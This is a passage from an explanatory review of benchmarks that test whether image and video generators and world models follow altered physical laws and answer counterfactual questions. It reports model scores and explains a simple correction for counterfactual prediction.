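| BAGEL | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

All 14 generators scored lower on each successive column. The difference between the last two columns, which resembles the imagination gap, is only 0.09 for Nano Banana Pro. Part of the drop from the first column to the others comes from the scoring rule, which gives an altered-law image zero if the ordinary version of the same scenario scored below 0.5. This rule affects the weaker generators most.

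Lei and colleagues attribute the failures partly to learned associations that the generators can't set aside. In a follow-up test, they gave ten open generators simple symbols and a rule to apply, which left little to draw. FLUX.2-dev scored 0.53 on real rules and 0.52 on altered ones, and Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. This suggests that these two also had trouble applying rules, whether or not the rules contradicted their training. Associations do play some part, since replacing the names of familiar objects with descriptions raised every open generator's score on altered laws, but only by 0.01 to 0.09.

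### Videos that should differ

This test is harder for video generators, because a change has to affect the whole course of events. *What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from a real frame of a driving or robot-arm video and pairs it with two prompts that differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car brakes gently or hard. Neither prompt mentions the result. A VLM judges each generated video separately and then judges whether the two differ as physics predicts.

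Grok Imagine did best on the paired checks, scoring 51.7% across the 319 pairs, just ahead of Veo 3.1 at 50.9%. The four open models averaged 27.8%. Seedance 2.0 had the best score when videos were judged one at a time, 69.5%, but scored only 41.8% on the paired checks. HunyuanVideo 1.5 passed the physics check on 64.4% of single videos but 12.2% of pairs.

Cai and colleagues conclude that plausible videos often hide a failure to respond to the change, though the clearest cases are less common than the averages suggest. In the 314 cases where both videos passed every separate check, the outcome of the pair was wrong 8.3% of the time. Most failed pairs therefore contain at least one video that was faulty on its own. In the other failed pairs, a user relying on the generator to compare two actions would get a convincing wrong answer.

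The generators responded best to changes with large visible effects. Pairs ended in the right difference 40.4% of the time when force or speed changed, 14.2% when friction changed, and 7.4% when an object's mass changed. A light cup and a heavy block can look alike in the first frame, so the generator has to turn a word in the prompt into different motion.

In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 chain reactions, such as rows of dominoes, and then deleted, moved or resized an object or changed its mass. A good video should change only what depends on that object. The nine open models they tested rarely stopped or started the right motion. Where motion should have stayed the same, the best overlap with the correct motion was only about 0.25 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect.

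Overlap is a strict measure for a chain reaction because small differences grow with every collision, so a model could produce a sensible sequence and still score poorly. But in 84.4% of the 90 videos checked, the first mistake was that the scene didn't stay consistent or an expected event never happened, which means these models often failed before they reached the part of the task that tests cause and effect.

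Consistency can also fail when a video changes but shouldn't. *CRONOS* (2026) therefore includes changes in camera angle and surface appearance, which should not affect the motion, as well as changes of object that may affect it.

### Using what actually happened

Even a generator that passed all these tests would need something more to answer counterfactual questions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the example of a boat that an unseen current pushes off course. The counterfactual question is where the boat would have gone if the pilot had steered differently in the same current. The paper proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened after each action can't answer this by itself, however much data it has. The same limit applies to Nayebi's capable agents.

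The current has left its mark on the observed outcome, however, and a simple correction makes use of that. Let y be where the boat ended up after action a, and f(a) where the world model predicts it would end up. The estimate for a different action a′ is

$$\hat y_{a'}=y+f(a')-f(a)$$

Suppose the model predicts that the boat will go 10 m east if the pilot steers east and 10 m north if the pilot steers north. The pilot steered east, and the boat ended up 10 m east and 3 m south. With positions written as (east, north), the estimate for steering north is (10, −3) + (0, 10) − (10, 0) = (0, 7). This calculation carries the 3 m of southward drift over to the imagined trip, which is abduction without a named quantity for the current.

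On four simulated systems, the correction let the model explain 86–96% of the variation in counterfactual outcomes, up from 38–46%, without retraining. It works over short periods when the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. It would be less reliable when the drift determines whether the boat hits a rock, because a small difference then has a large effect.

### The case for world models

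Companies that build world models see such shortcomings as a stage on the way to general simulators. World Labs, which announced its Atlas model in September 2026, says that world models can render imagined places, simulate the real world and help robots plan. According to *Atlas* (2026), the model works with text, images, video and 3D data and improves as the company trains it with more computing power. World Labs says it expects this improvement to continue. If it does, the same network could handle gardens, kitchens and streets without anyone writing a separate language for each.

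The company's own examples also show why a complete picture isn't always an answer. From one ground-level photograph of a garden, Atlas generates a view from the air. World Labs says that the garden is accurate and the rest is imagined. With a second photograph, the cottage next to the garden is accurate too, and with a third, so is the main house. An invented house may be enough for a film-maker, but someone who asks what actually stands next to the garden needs to know which parts of the picture are invented.

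### Exact results or complete pictures

*FlowBench* directly compares explicit geometry with a generator at predicting how a picture would change when an object moved. The geometric system used separate networks to find the object, outline it and estimate depth, and it also received the camera's true settings. The generator was PSI-0.6 after training.

| | Explicit geometry | Trained PSI-0.6 |
|---|---|---|
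| Correct predictions | 50.8% | 61.7% |
| Average error in direction | 1.4° | 8.6° |
| Cases with no predicted movement | 15.0% | 0.3% |

When the explicit system moved something, it was far more exact about direction than the generator. But in 15% of cases it moved nothing, probably because one of its networks had missed the object. The generator nearly always produced some movement and was more often close enough to count.

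This trade-off is sharper in messy scenes. A program needs a name and a set of numbers for everything that affects the answer. These are easy to specify for boxes on a grid but hard for a crumpled blanket. On videos of cloth, ropes and liquids, a VLM that answered directly did better than one that built an explicit simulation. An image generator can draw a blanket without a formula for it, but the drawing may not show how the blanket would fall.

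Writing code takes more computation at first and less later. Vis2State may call its VLM up to 22 times for one puzzle, and it produced 1.7 to 2.8 times as much text as the same tools did without a separate state. Once the program exists, trying another change takes a fraction of a second and no further calls to the VLM, whereas a generator has to draw a new picture or video for every change.

A program is also easier to check. Anyone can compare the entry for the wall at (1,3) with the puzzle and read the rules in the code. As Jin and colleagues warn, a program that runs without errors can still start from a wrong state, so someone has to make that comparison. Fully checking a generated picture requires knowing the true outcome, which is what the question asked for. Users can still test for some errors without knowing the answer. Objects that the change doesn't affect should be the same in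 both pictures, and a video of hard braking should show a shorter stopping distance than one of gentle braking.
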